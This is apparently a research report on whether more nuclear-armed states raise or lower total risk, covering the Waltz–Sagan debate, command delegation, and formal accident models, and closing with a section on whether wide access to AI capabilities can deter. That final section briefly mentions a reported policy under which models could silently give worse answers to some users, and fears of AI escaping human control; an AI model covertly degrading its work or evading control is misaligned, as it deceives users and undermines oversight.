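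None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident since. High-reliability theorists can fairly say they would expect this record. The incidents weaken Waltz's reasoning more than theirs, because American commanders had strong incentives to be careful and some still bypassed locks, overlooked obvious risks and hid the evidence.

### Why new nuclear states might do worse

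Waltz asked why new nuclear states should have more trouble than the old ones, all of which got through an early period with crude weapons. Sagan gives several reasons. The simplest is that safety devices are expensive, and they are also hard to design. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed so much uranium into the core that, in one inspector's opinion, a rifle bullet could have set it off.

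Secrecy makes it harder to build safe nuclear weapons. Most of the newer nuclear states developed their weapons covertly to avoid a diplomatic reaction. Few people could check the safety work, and there was no public debate in which to challenge the military. A secret programme also cannot run the full-scale tests engineers need to develop safer designs. South Africa's engineers judged that their first device, which they had never tested, could not meet the safety standards they were drawing up.

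Civilian oversight is often weak as well. In some states the military runs the government, and in others civilian leaders are so afraid of a coup that they promote officers for loyalty instead of competence. Sagan adds that even in India, a long-standing democracy, political leaders did not thoroughly supervise the nuclear weapons complex.

He thinks this matters for deliberate war too, because officers find preventive war more attractive than civilians do. They tend to believe war is coming anyway, they like to choose when to attack, and they leave the aftermath to politicians. In 1953 Nathan Twining, a senior US Air Force general, urged his colleagues to be ready for general war before the Soviet Union could destroy the United States. President Eisenhower was unconvinced, and the following year he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

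India had a similar episode in 1986–87, when its army held a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border. Sagan (2004), in *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia*, concludes that the army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, apparently hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. In January 1987 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, Sundarji and a few officials discussed striking first. Sundarji said that India's cities could be protected from retaliation, but could not explain how. An adviser from the defence ministry argued that there was too much to lose, and the others came to agree.

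The evidence that military officers are especially biased toward preventive war is weaker than the evidence about accidents. Sagan himself notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive war against the Soviet Union, and that both American officers and civilians advised against using the atomic bomb in Korea in late 1950. Civilian governments ordered the raid on Osiraq in 1981 and the attacks on Iran in 2025, so civilian control does not prevent every preventive war, though it may prevent some.

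New nuclear rivals also tend to be neighbours, so they have less time to check a warning. At the start of the Cold War, the superpowers had many hours to check reports of approaching bombers. Missiles cut this time to about thirty minutes in the 1960s. It fell below ten minutes only in the 1970s, when missile submarines began to patrol off the superpowers' coasts, and by then both sides had long experience with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had very little time from the start.

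Political turmoil adds to the risk. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a missile with a live nuclear warhead to be fired 800 kilometres across China. According to Sagan, he knew how risky this was but wanted a public success that would protect the weapons programme from political radicals.

These reasons do not apply equally to every possible new nuclear state. South Korea has money, engineers and an elected government, so it would avoid several of the problems, but it has a hostile neighbour across the border. The organisational case against the spread of nuclear weapons is strongest for poor, unstable states with powerful enemies nearby.

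### The always/never problem

Better locks and stricter rules are only a partial solution, because some safety measures make the weapons harder to use when a government wants to use them. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, since leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. Arceneaux (2019) writes in *Beyond the Rubicon* that making an arsenal more reliable weakens its protection against accidental and unauthorised use, while making it safer leaves it more exposed to a first strike.

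A government that worries most about accidental or unauthorised use keeps control of its weapons at the centre. It can store warheads apart from missiles, require several people to act together, or fit electronic locks that open only with a code from the leadership. If an enemy then kills the leaders or cuts their communications, the weapons may be unusable. An enemy who thinks this would work has a reason to try it, so too much central control can weaken deterrence by punishment.

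A government that worries most about its nuclear weapons failing to fire when needed lets lower-ranking officers launch them on their own if they lose contact with its leaders. An enemy then can't prevent retaliation by killing those leaders, but many more people can start a nuclear war, by mistake or on purpose.

Iraq chose the second course in 1990, though with chemical and biological weapons. Sagan reports that Saddam Hussein gave senior officers in a special security force 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. They were ordered to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and they could treat a complete loss of contact with the capital as evidence. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition store near Basra, causing an explosion so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington about it. If governments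 with satellite data could be unsure what had happened, an Iraqi officer who had lost contact with Baghdad might well have wrongly concluded that it was a nuclear attack.

### Delegation as a matter of timing

Studies from the Cold War and the 1990s usually sorted states into those that kept control at the centre and those that delegated it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that this division is misleading, because every state must give its crews the physical ability to launch at some point if they are ever to fire. States differ in when they do this. A crew with the ability to launch may still have no authority to do so without an order.

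| When crews get the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | The United States in the Cold War; British missile submarines | Complacency, and a chance of accident or unauthorised use that adds up over the years |
| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea | Crews take over an unfamiliar task under extreme stress |
| In the middle of a war | Israel in 1973 and South Africa in the 1980s, if they would have handed over control at all | The outside help that the state hopes for comes too late |
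| Late in a war | China | The enemy destroys the state's ability to retaliate |

Israel and South Africa belong in a separate row because, unusually, they planned to reveal or test a weapon if they were losing a war, to alarm the United States into helping them.

Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, uses a similar three-stage scheme and is most worried about states that delegate during peacetime or early in a crisis. If a state delegates early in a crisis, the enemy may mistake the assembly of weapons for preparation to attack. Officers also gain influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders most need to calm things down, and the change comes when neither side knows what is going on. Arceneaux thinks late delegation is safest for everyone else, although the state that chooses it risks being unable to answer a first strike.

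A government can delay delegating control only if its communications will survive an attack, and Narang notes that few states have the money to build communications that would. Poverty and a strong enemy therefore push a state towards delegating early, even if its leaders would prefer to wait.

Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons could weaken in a crisis. Narang believes that in peacetime it keeps them under tight central control, with their components stored separately. But Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to stop an invasion by India's stronger army, and it has short-range missiles called Nasr that it would send close to the front. These would be useless if Indian forces overran them or cut their communications before an order arrived. So if India's army mobilised along the border, Pakistan would probably assemble the missiles and prepare to send them out, perhaps with no physical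 lock left on them. Narang remarks that Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one, because every brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge whether the country's survival was at stake.

Much of this is inference, since states closely guard the details of these arrangements. Narang also points out that the danger may serve Pakistan's purpose. If India knows that Pakistan will lose some control of its weapons once Indian troops cross the border, India has another reason not to invade. This is close to Powell's explanation of Kargil, in which the weaker side benefits from the risk of nuclear war.

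Sagan observes that scattering Pakistan's nuclear weapons in a crisis protects them from an Indian strike but also makes them easier for terrorists to steal, perhaps with help from insiders. Before September 2001, he writes, Pakistan had no dedicated programme to check that the officers and guards of its nuclear forces were psychologically stable and reliable. After President Musharraf decided to support the American war against the Taliban, he removed several intelligence officers who had ties to the group.

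India has a stronger army, so it has had less need to hurry. At first it planned, like China, to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear attack. Narang sees signs that India may be moving towards earlier delegation, so that it could strike Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan used them. He adds that control may differ across an arsenal. India might keep tight control of its land-based missiles until late in a war, but have to give submarine crews the ability to fire as soon as they go to sea.

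A state's command and control depends on its domestic politics as well as its enemies. Arceneaux draws on archives and interviews with officials in India, Pakistan and South Africa to develop an explanation based on three factors: whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to the regime are, and how independent the military is. These factors can conflict, because fear of an invasion gives a leader good reason to delegate control of weapons, while fear of a coup is a good reason not to.

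### Are small arsenals safer?

Jordan Seng defended the optimists in a 1997 article, *Less is More*, arguing that small nuclear states have advantages in command and control. A few hidden weapons need only a small and simple organisation, which leaders can watch closely. If the enemy cannot find the weapons, leaders also do not need to fire them within minutes. In Perrow's terms, a small hidden arsenal should be less complex and less tightly coupled than the American or Soviet one.

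Feaver replied in the same issue of the journal and, according to Knopf, set out the rival theories side by side so that scholars could test them against the historical record. He attributed to the pessimists the claim that organisational, psychological and strategic problems will inevitably spoil the outcomes that deterrence theory predicts. A smaller organisation has fewer such problems, but its leaders still have to choose between "always" and "never".

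Sagan agrees with Seng that the Indian and Pakistani arsenals are small and not complex, and counts it as good news that neither country normally keeps warheads on its missiles. But he thinks that the structure of an arsenal matters more than its size, and that the short distance between the two countries makes their relationship tightly coupled however few weapons they have. In May 1998, just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, its intelligence officers wrongly warned the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site.

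Seng's argument also depends on the weapons staying hidden, and organisations are often bad at hiding things. The Indian press reported that Indian intelligence had located Pakistani M-11 missiles by looking for special communications terminals and for garages with unusually wide curves in the road outside. Sagan writes that the Soviet navy put up a sign on a beach telling fishermen not to anchor near a secret communications cable. An American submarine crew found the cable, tapped it and learned when and where Soviet missile submarines would patrol. If a government discovers in a crisis that its enemy knows where its weapons are, it will feel pressure to move them, arm them and delegate control. Small arsenals are probably safer in peacetime, as Seng thought, but much of that advantage could disappear in such a crisis.

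Michael Cohen, another political scientist, argued in 2016 that Sagan blames organisations for dangers that political leaders create. The most dangerous nuclear accidents have happened in crises, and those crises tend to begin when a leader with new nuclear weapons tries to change the status quo. An accident in calm times is far less likely to lead to nuclear war. Cohen also found that leaders become less aggressive as they gain experience with the weapons.

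The missile crisis fits his argument, since a test launch from California would have alarmed nobody in an ordinary week. But the bad routines at Vandenberg made the crisis more dangerous. An organisation's accident can start a war when leaders have created the conditions for it. Cohen's finding about experience is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the danger fades, but it also means that a new nuclear state is likely to provoke crises in the years when its crews know least about handling the weapons.

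### The missile that India launched by mistake

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by accident. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India arms with conventional warheads, and it carried no live warhead. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it. Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force said three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

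Optimists can point out that Pakistan did not fire back and that the matter ended in diplomatic protests. The accident is also weak evidence about nuclear weapons, which India guards more closely than ordinary missiles. It happened in a quiet month, so the mild outcome is what Cohen would predict.

Pessimists worry about how ordinary the accident was. Indian staff failed to follow a procedure and sent a missile into nuclear-armed Pakistan, which had only a few minutes to decide what it was. India first blamed a technical fault and then three individuals, which fits Sagan's claim that organisations tend to blame operators. Dismissing them may have been justified, but it does not explain why three people's mistakes were enough to launch a missile. If this had happened in May 2025, when India was deliberately hitting targets in Pakistan, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to think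 the missile was an accident.

### Learning from near misses

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. It also describes 14 ways in which such a war could begin, including false alarms, unauthorised explosions and the deliberate escalation of a conventional war. In the NORAD test tape incident, a false warning reached a national command centre.

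Estimating a probability from such a list is much harder, because it requires knowing how close each incident came to war. If, for illustration, each of 60 incidents had a one in a thousand chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so is about 6%. If each had a one in a hundred chance, it is about 45%. The historical record is not enough to tell which of these is nearer the truth. Baum and colleagues do not rate the incidents for closeness because experts disagree too much. Some think many of the incidents came very close to nuclear war, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that none since the Second World War has.

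Historians disagree about how close the most famous case came to a nuclear launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the account that Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov's refusal prevented a launch. Baum and colleagues cite another account, in which Arkhipov helped calm the captain but the submarine was never close to firing.

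Optimists and pessimists can also both cite the same near miss. When officers catch a false alarm, one safeguard has worked, but only after others failed. The number of known incidents also depends on how open a country is. Sagan wrote mostly about American accidents partly because there was more evidence about American operations, and even that evidence was false for a time at Malmstrom. A short list of known accidents in North Korea or Pakistan is therefore weak evidence that their weapons are safe.

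According to Knopf, several scholars who compared the two theories with the record of newer nuclear states concluded that the optimists' theory did better, partly because crises between these states had ended without full-scale war. But Knopf also quotes Feaver's reply that a theory correctly predicting peace 99.5% of the time would be a triumph for social science, yet the other 0.5% could still include a nuclear war.

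Keeping weapons on high alert probably makes a deliberate attack less likely and an accidental launch more likely. Baum and colleagues give this as an example of a choice that governments have to make even though nobody has measured either probability. Sagan would give up some readiness for safety. He thinks the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads stored away from their missiles, and civilian control.

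## How total risk changes as the number of holders grows

Nuclear weapons can make their holders more cautious, as Waltz argued, and also lead to accidents, as Sagan argued, so whether one more holder makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of this trade-off since the early 1980s. Nearly all are about states with nuclear weapons, but much of the arithmetic applies to any dangerous capability.

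### Counting the dangerous pairs

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. Under this assumption, the chance of a conflict turning nuclear first rises and then falls as more states arm, reaching zero when every state has the weapons.

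The number of dangerous pairs of states rises and then falls as more states arm. A pair is dangerous when one state is armed and the other is not, so if *n* out of *N* states are armed, there are *n*(*N* − *n*) dangerous pairs. With ten states, there are 9 such pairs when one is armed, 25 when five are, 9 when nine are, and none when all ten are.

In the model, a pair of states is dangerous when one is armed and the other is not. Nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons. A tenth nuclear state would remove nine dangerous pairs and create 183, and the total would keep rising as more states armed, until about half of them had nuclear weapons. Applied to the whole world, the model is therefore an argument against a tenth nuclear state. It supports spread only in selected places, such as a region with two enemies of which one already has the bomb, because arming the other removes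 the only dangerous pair.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so counting them all equally is a poor measure of the real danger. Only one side was armed in the only nuclear attacks in history, on Japan in 1945, but nuclear-armed states have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine without using the weapons. Bell and Miller also found that pairs with one armed side are no more prone to war than other pairs. Pairs with two armed sides are not perfectly safe either, as the Kargil war showed. The count also leaves out the years when a state is still building its weapons and may be attacked for it.

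The result depends most on how dangerous a pair of armed states is assumed to be. Berkowitz (1985) argued in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War* that optimists and pessimists are each probably right some of the time, depending on how well nuclear powers can deter one another. If ten states are all armed, there are 45 armed pairs. If only one of the ten is armed, there are nine pairs in which nuclear war is possible. The fully armed world therefore has less deliberate nuclear war only if a pair of armed states is less than one-fifth as dangerous as a pair with one armed side. With 100 states, it would have to be less than one-fiftieth as dangerous, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states.

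### Adding accidents

Suppose each holder has the same chance *a* of causing an accidental disaster in any year, independently of the others. A holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *a*, and all *n* holders do so with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. The chance of at least one accidental disaster that year is therefore 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*.

If *a*, each holder's yearly chance of an accident, is 0.1% (a figure chosen for illustration), the yearly chance of at least one accident is 0.9% with 9 holders, 4.9% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. Quincy Wright, an American political scientist, used the same formula in 1942 for crises that might escalate to war. *Mathematical Contributions to the Scientific Understanding of War* (Cioffi-Revilla, 1989) applied it to crises involving major powers, about 13% of which had historically led to war. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in five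 crises is about 50%.

Nobody knows the value of *a*, the yearly chance of an accidental explosion per state, for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have held these weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, counted from each state's first weapon, without an accidental nuclear explosion. If *a* were 1%, the probability of that record would be below 1%, so *a* is probably lower. But the probability would be 61% if *a* were 0.1% and 95% if it were 0.01%, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between those two values.

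Partial failures are more informative. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. Hellman treats nuclear near misses as the same kind of warning and puts the risk of nuclear deterrence failing, by any route, at very roughly 1% a year. Rendall's guess for the Cold War was the same. But people can disagree widely about how close an incident came to disaster, as the dispute over the submarine B-59 shows.

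### The condition for one more holder

Let *D*(*n*) be the yearly chance of deliberate use when there are *n* holders. If deliberate use and accidents are independent, the chance of a year with neither is (1 − *D*(*n*)) × (1 − *a*)^*n*. One more holder improves that chance only if

*D*(*n*) − *D*(*n* + 1) > *a* × (1 − *D*(*n* + 1)).

When the risks are small, the final bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. Total risk then falls only if the new holder reduces the risk of deliberate use by more than the accident risk it adds.

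The table applies this to ten states, using invented yearly risks: a 0.05% chance of deliberate nuclear use in each dangerous pair, no chance of it between two armed states, and a 0.1% chance of an accident in each armed state. The totals are simple sums.

| Armed states | Dangerous pairs | Deliberate use | Accidents | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 25 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 1.75% |
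| 9 | 9 | 0.45% | 0.9% | 1.35% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Arming the tenth state easily meets the condition, because it removes 0.45 points of deliberate risk and adds 0.1 points of accident risk. But a world where every state is armed is almost twice as dangerous as a world with one armed state, even on the table's assumption that deterrence between armed states never fails.

Deterrence can at most reduce the chance of deliberate use to zero, but each new holder adds its own chance of an accident. If the chance of deliberate use is 1% a year and each new holder adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident, more than ten new holders would raise the total risk even if they deterred all deliberate use. So even if Waltz's argument holds for a handful of states, it can fail for a thousand holders.

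A newcomer may also deter less than its arsenal suggests. Cioffi-Revilla cites the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who listed six things a deterrent must do, including surviving an attack, getting the order through and penetrating the enemy's defences. All six have to work, so their probabilities multiply, and the deterrent is less reliable than its weakest part. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, retaliation succeeds about 74% of the time. Waltz would answer that this is ample, because a much smaller chance of losing a city would deter most governments.

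These comparisons treat an accident and a war as equally bad. If an accident would do a tenth of the harm of a deliberate attack, it should count for a tenth as much, and wider spread becomes more acceptable. The discount should be smaller for nuclear weapons, because an accidental explosion could itself start a war. For accidents that do limited damage and can recur, the expected number is a better measure than the chance of at least one. If 1,000 holders each have a 0.1% chance of an accident per year, the expected number is one a year, and it rises in proportion to the number of holders.

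### Unequal holders

Real holders are not equally careful. Suppose nine have a 0.01% yearly chance of an accident and a tenth has a 1% chance. The total is about 1.09%, and the careless holder accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Making the other nine perfect would barely help. What matters most is who the worst holders are, and a larger group is more likely to include very bad ones. (The same is true of copies of an AI model if some have a supervisor and others have none.)

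Some holders are harder to deter than others. A newcomer that has no territory to lose, or that expects nobody to identify it, may make deliberate use more likely. If it does, total risk rises however few accidents the newcomer has.

### Linked failures

The accident formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they often are not. Holders may share a fault, such as a defective component bought from the same supplier. In the extreme case, 50 holders with a 0.1% chance each would either all fail together or all avoid failure. The chance of a year with any accidents would drop from 4.9% to 0.1%, but such a year would bring 50 at once. This would be worse if the world could cope with one accident but not with 50.

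One failure can also set off another. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how the United States or Russia might launch missiles after a false alarm. It assumes that in calm periods both countries wait for warnings from both satellites and radar, but that in a crisis they might act on a warning from only one. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. A private group with a single bomb could thus start a war between states that had been deterring each other. Hellman says that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause an international crisis and so raise the risk of an American war with Russia or China.

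Holders' fear of each other can raise the risk of attack even before anything has gone wrong. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). One side worries that the other might strike, the other side knows this and worries about being struck first, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen between two entirely rational players.

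If any two holders can misread each other, the number of pairs at risk grows much faster than the number of holders. Nine holders form 36 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. For total risk not to rise, the deterrence a new holder adds must offset both its own accident risk and the risk of a misunderstanding with each existing holder.

### Learning

Experience supports the optimists' case if it makes holders safer quickly enough. A holder with a constant 1% yearly chance of an accident has about a 40% chance of at least one in fifty years. If its risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that it ever has an accident is only about 2%. Rendall's objection, that any constant risk eventually makes an accident nearly certain, does not apply to a risk that shrinks this fast. But nobody has shown that nuclear risk falls this quickly, and in 1973 American commands repeated some of the unsafe operations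 of 1962.

In this example, learning alone doesn't explain why Waltz wanted spread to be slow, because every newcomer goes through the same dangerous early years whenever it arrives. Slow spread helps if later holders can copy the safety measures of earlier ones, or if two inexperienced holders are especially dangerous to each other. Both seem plausible for nuclear weapons, although secrecy makes copying harder. Cohen's finding that new nuclear leaders provoke more crises is a reason not to have many of them at once.

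Hellman points out that models with constant risk also ignore how much risk varies over time. The worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the nuclear risk between 1955 and the time Hellman wrote. Hellman still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody can say when the next such month will come.

### Can a model settle the effect on deliberate war?

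The condition under which one more holder would lower total risk is hard to check because it depends on how far deliberate use would fall. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito took up this problem in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981). They also used a formal model of weapons levels to argue that an arms race can lead to peace by leaving both sides able to retaliate, and that disarmament can lead to war by leaving one side with so few weapons that the other could destroy them all. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objected that their results rested on questionable assumptions about what would start or deter a nuclear attack and what nuclear war would be like.

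By the 1990s, Brito and Intriligator were doubtful about the whole formal debate. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996) pointed out that one has to know how much each state's likelihood of starting a nuclear war changes as others arm, not just whether it rises or falls.

Suppose nine nuclear states each have a small chance *q* of starting a war in a given year, for a total of about 9*q*. A tenth state then arms, and all ten become more cautious. If each state's chance falls by 5%, the total rises to 10 × 0.95*q*, or 9.5*q*. If it falls by 15%, the total drops to 8.5*q*. At 10%, the total stays the same. A theory that predicts only "more caution" is consistent with either a rise or a drop. Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not predict the size of the change.

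*War Is in the Error Term* argues that if war comes from rational decisions, it usually depends on things nobody can observe beforehand, such as each side's private beliefs about the other. Nobody could therefore predict which disputes will end in war, even with a correct theory. Researchers might still be able to estimate averages over many disputes, but nuclear-armed rivals have had too few for that.

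Brito and Intriligator concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons probably affects the chance of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent behaviour. This seems reasonable, but it does not follow from their criticism of the models, because the change in deliberate risk could be large even if it cannot be measured. The better reason to give accidents more weight is that the direction of their effect is much clearer. A new holder adds its own chance of an accident, but it might either raise or lower the risk of deliberate use.

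### Accident risk as a deterrent

The calculations so far treat deliberate use and accidents as separate, but the fear of accidents also deters. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, starts from the problem that if two states both have second-strike forces, neither can credibly threaten to launch over anything less than its survival, because launching would be suicide.

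A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war, but it can start or continue a crisis that might get out of hand. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither government fully controls events, so both run a risk that grows as the crisis continues. The side that first finds the risk intolerable gives way.

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept to prevail. If giving way is a loss of 1 and nuclear war a loss of 20, to use invented numbers, a state will hold out while the risk stays below 5%. When both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at once and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each thinks it may be more resolute than the other. Powell warns that the relative stability between the superpowers after 1962 may be a poor guide to crises involving new nuclear states.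 Every new holder also creates pairs of rivals that have never tested each other's resolve.

*Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) finds a weak version of Schelling's strategy in Russia's attempts to deter the United States and NATO from increasing support for Ukraine. If such threats work, eliminating the risk of accidental nuclear escalation would have a drawback, since it would make conventional war less frightening.

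Accident risk deters an attack only to the extent that attacking would increase it. A missile that explodes during maintenance when there is no crisis deters nobody, because the other side could not have prevented it by behaving differently. In the condition for one more holder, *a* should therefore cover all the accidents a newcomer would have, and *D* should allow for any wars that fear of losing control prevents.

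A state that makes threats of this kind also faces a trade-off, because more military pressure usually brings more danger. Powell (2015) models this trade-off in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* and finds that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can ease the trade-off if it has a limited conventional operation that would succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect.

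### Schram's model

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) approaches the trade-off differently, by considering how long a war would last. A defender chooses how strongly to arm, which sets its probability *p* of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize something both want, and the defender decides whether to fight. If they fight, the war can end in a conventional victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange.

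Wars between evenly matched armies last longer, which leaves more time for them to turn nuclear. In the model, the war ends conventionally at a rate of *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *α* sets the general pace of conventional war, and turns nuclear at a rate *r*. (Schram writes this rate as *n*, which this report uses for the number of holders.) If *α* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, a war between equals has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender has a 90% chance of winning, the chance of the war turning nuclear is 0.9%.

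To deter the challenger, the defender must be strong enough that it is willing to fight, which requires *p* to be at least 1 − *αv*/(*c* + *rN*), and that war is unattractive to the challenger, which requires *p* to be at least *αv*/(*c* + *rN*). Here *v* is the value of the prize, *c* the cost of conventional war per unit of time and *N* the cost of a nuclear exchange. Schram lets these differ between the two sides, but the effect is easier to see if they are equal.

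With *α* = 1, *c* = 1 and *N* = 100, raising the rate of accidental escalation from 0.03 to 0.04 can make deterrence easier or harder, depending on the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 3 to each side, the strength needed for deterrence falls from 0.75 to 0.60, because the challenger has more to fear. If the prize is worth only 1, the strength needed rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The challenger still has more to fear, but so does the defender, which now needs a better chance of winning before it will fight. A challenger that knows the defender won't fight can take the prize unopposed. Schram suggests that nuclear risk therefore helped to protect West Germany, which both blocs valued highly, and was less useful to the United States in places it cared less about, such as Vietnam.

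Schram also finds that wars become rarer as *r* rises, which supports Waltz. But part of the reason is that defenders sometimes give up without a fight, and fewer wars do not necessarily mean less nuclear risk. If a higher *r* halved the number of wars but tripled the chance that each turned nuclear, the overall risk of nuclear war would rise by 50%.

The wars that remain tend to be shorter, sometimes because a state uses overwhelming force to finish quickly. Schram interprets the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 this way. Khrushchev later told his son that the Americans might not have had time to intervene. Schram also applies this interpretation to India's decision in 2019 to send more than 40,000 extra soldiers and police into Kashmir when it ended the region's special status. Neither case is strong evidence, because governments have many other reasons to end or prevent a revolt quickly,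 as Schram partly acknowledges.

In one version of the model, the defender can choose *r*. It sometimes makes accidents more likely to frighten the challenger, and sometimes makes them less likely so that it is willing to fight. A state may therefore refuse safety measures that its neighbours want, which fits Narang's suspicion that loose control in wartime suits Pakistan.

Schram's model has only two states, both already armed, and all its nuclear risk comes from fighting. Schram therefore excludes the Cuban missile crisis, where the risk arose without a war. The limit to two states also matters, because it means either state can end the danger by backing down. If there are many holders, a state that backs down to one of them is still exposed to accidents by the others, so it gains less safety and has less reason to back down.

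## Whether AI capabilities can deter when many people have them

Waltz's idea that more holders can mean more safety has had a counterpart in AI since December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account in which the founders preferred many independent AI systems to AI controlled by big corporations, because the systems would check one another, much as people work together to stop criminals.

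The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether distributing AI widely would also empower Dr. Evil, the film villain. In the extracts reprinted in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), Musk said they had debated the question. Altman answered that most people are good, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single system far more powerful than everything else. The founding statement on OpenAI's website (2015) calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015), published a day after the launch, quoted a more cautious wording, "as is possible safely".

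### Preventing domination and preventing attacks

The founders claim both that wide access stops any one holder from dominating the rest and that it stops holders from attacking. Wide access could prevent domination without preventing attacks. If a thousand groups could each build a deadly virus, none could rule the others, but any group could still release its virus.

Most of the current case for wide access is about preventing domination. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work with the best systems. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. He proposes a well-funded research commons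 where scientists outside the companies could look for mistakes, though he doesn't want openness at all costs. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and on this view a well-behaved model can't replace democratic control.

Altman still holds a version of the founders' view. In April, he argued in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that it is much better for power to be spread among people than held by a few companies, although he could imagine trading some of this empowerment for resilience. In an August podcast interview, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he worried that AI might escape human control, but also that people frightened of this would give up a lot of liberty for safety and leave control in too few hands.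 OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models to itself, so it can withdraw the access it offers widely.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes the fullest case in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same month. He argues that a superintelligent lawyer would give someone an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but would make justice fairer than it is now if everyone did. He wants many people's AI agents, and several laboratories' models with different values, to check one another. Meta and OpenAI both want to sell AI to billions of people, so their leaders stand to gain if people accept this conclusion, but their fear of concentrated power may still be reasonable.

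Zuckerberg admits that such a balance could fail. A self-improving AI might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity, so a system running on a fraction of the world's computers could outmatch everyone else combined. Giving everybody a copy of a weaker model would do little to protect them from it.

Meta's essay bases its argument about hackers and terrorists on the police, the armed forces and other defenders having more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models. This supports having strong defenders, but it does not show that private holders of AI capabilities would deter one another.

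### What punishment requires

Altman's many AIs would stop a bad actor mainly by getting in the way, which is deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment has four requirements:

- Someone can identify the attacker.
- The attacker has something to lose that the victim, or a government acting for the victim, can threaten.
- The means of retaliation survive the attack.
- Both sides know enough about those means for the attacker to fear them.

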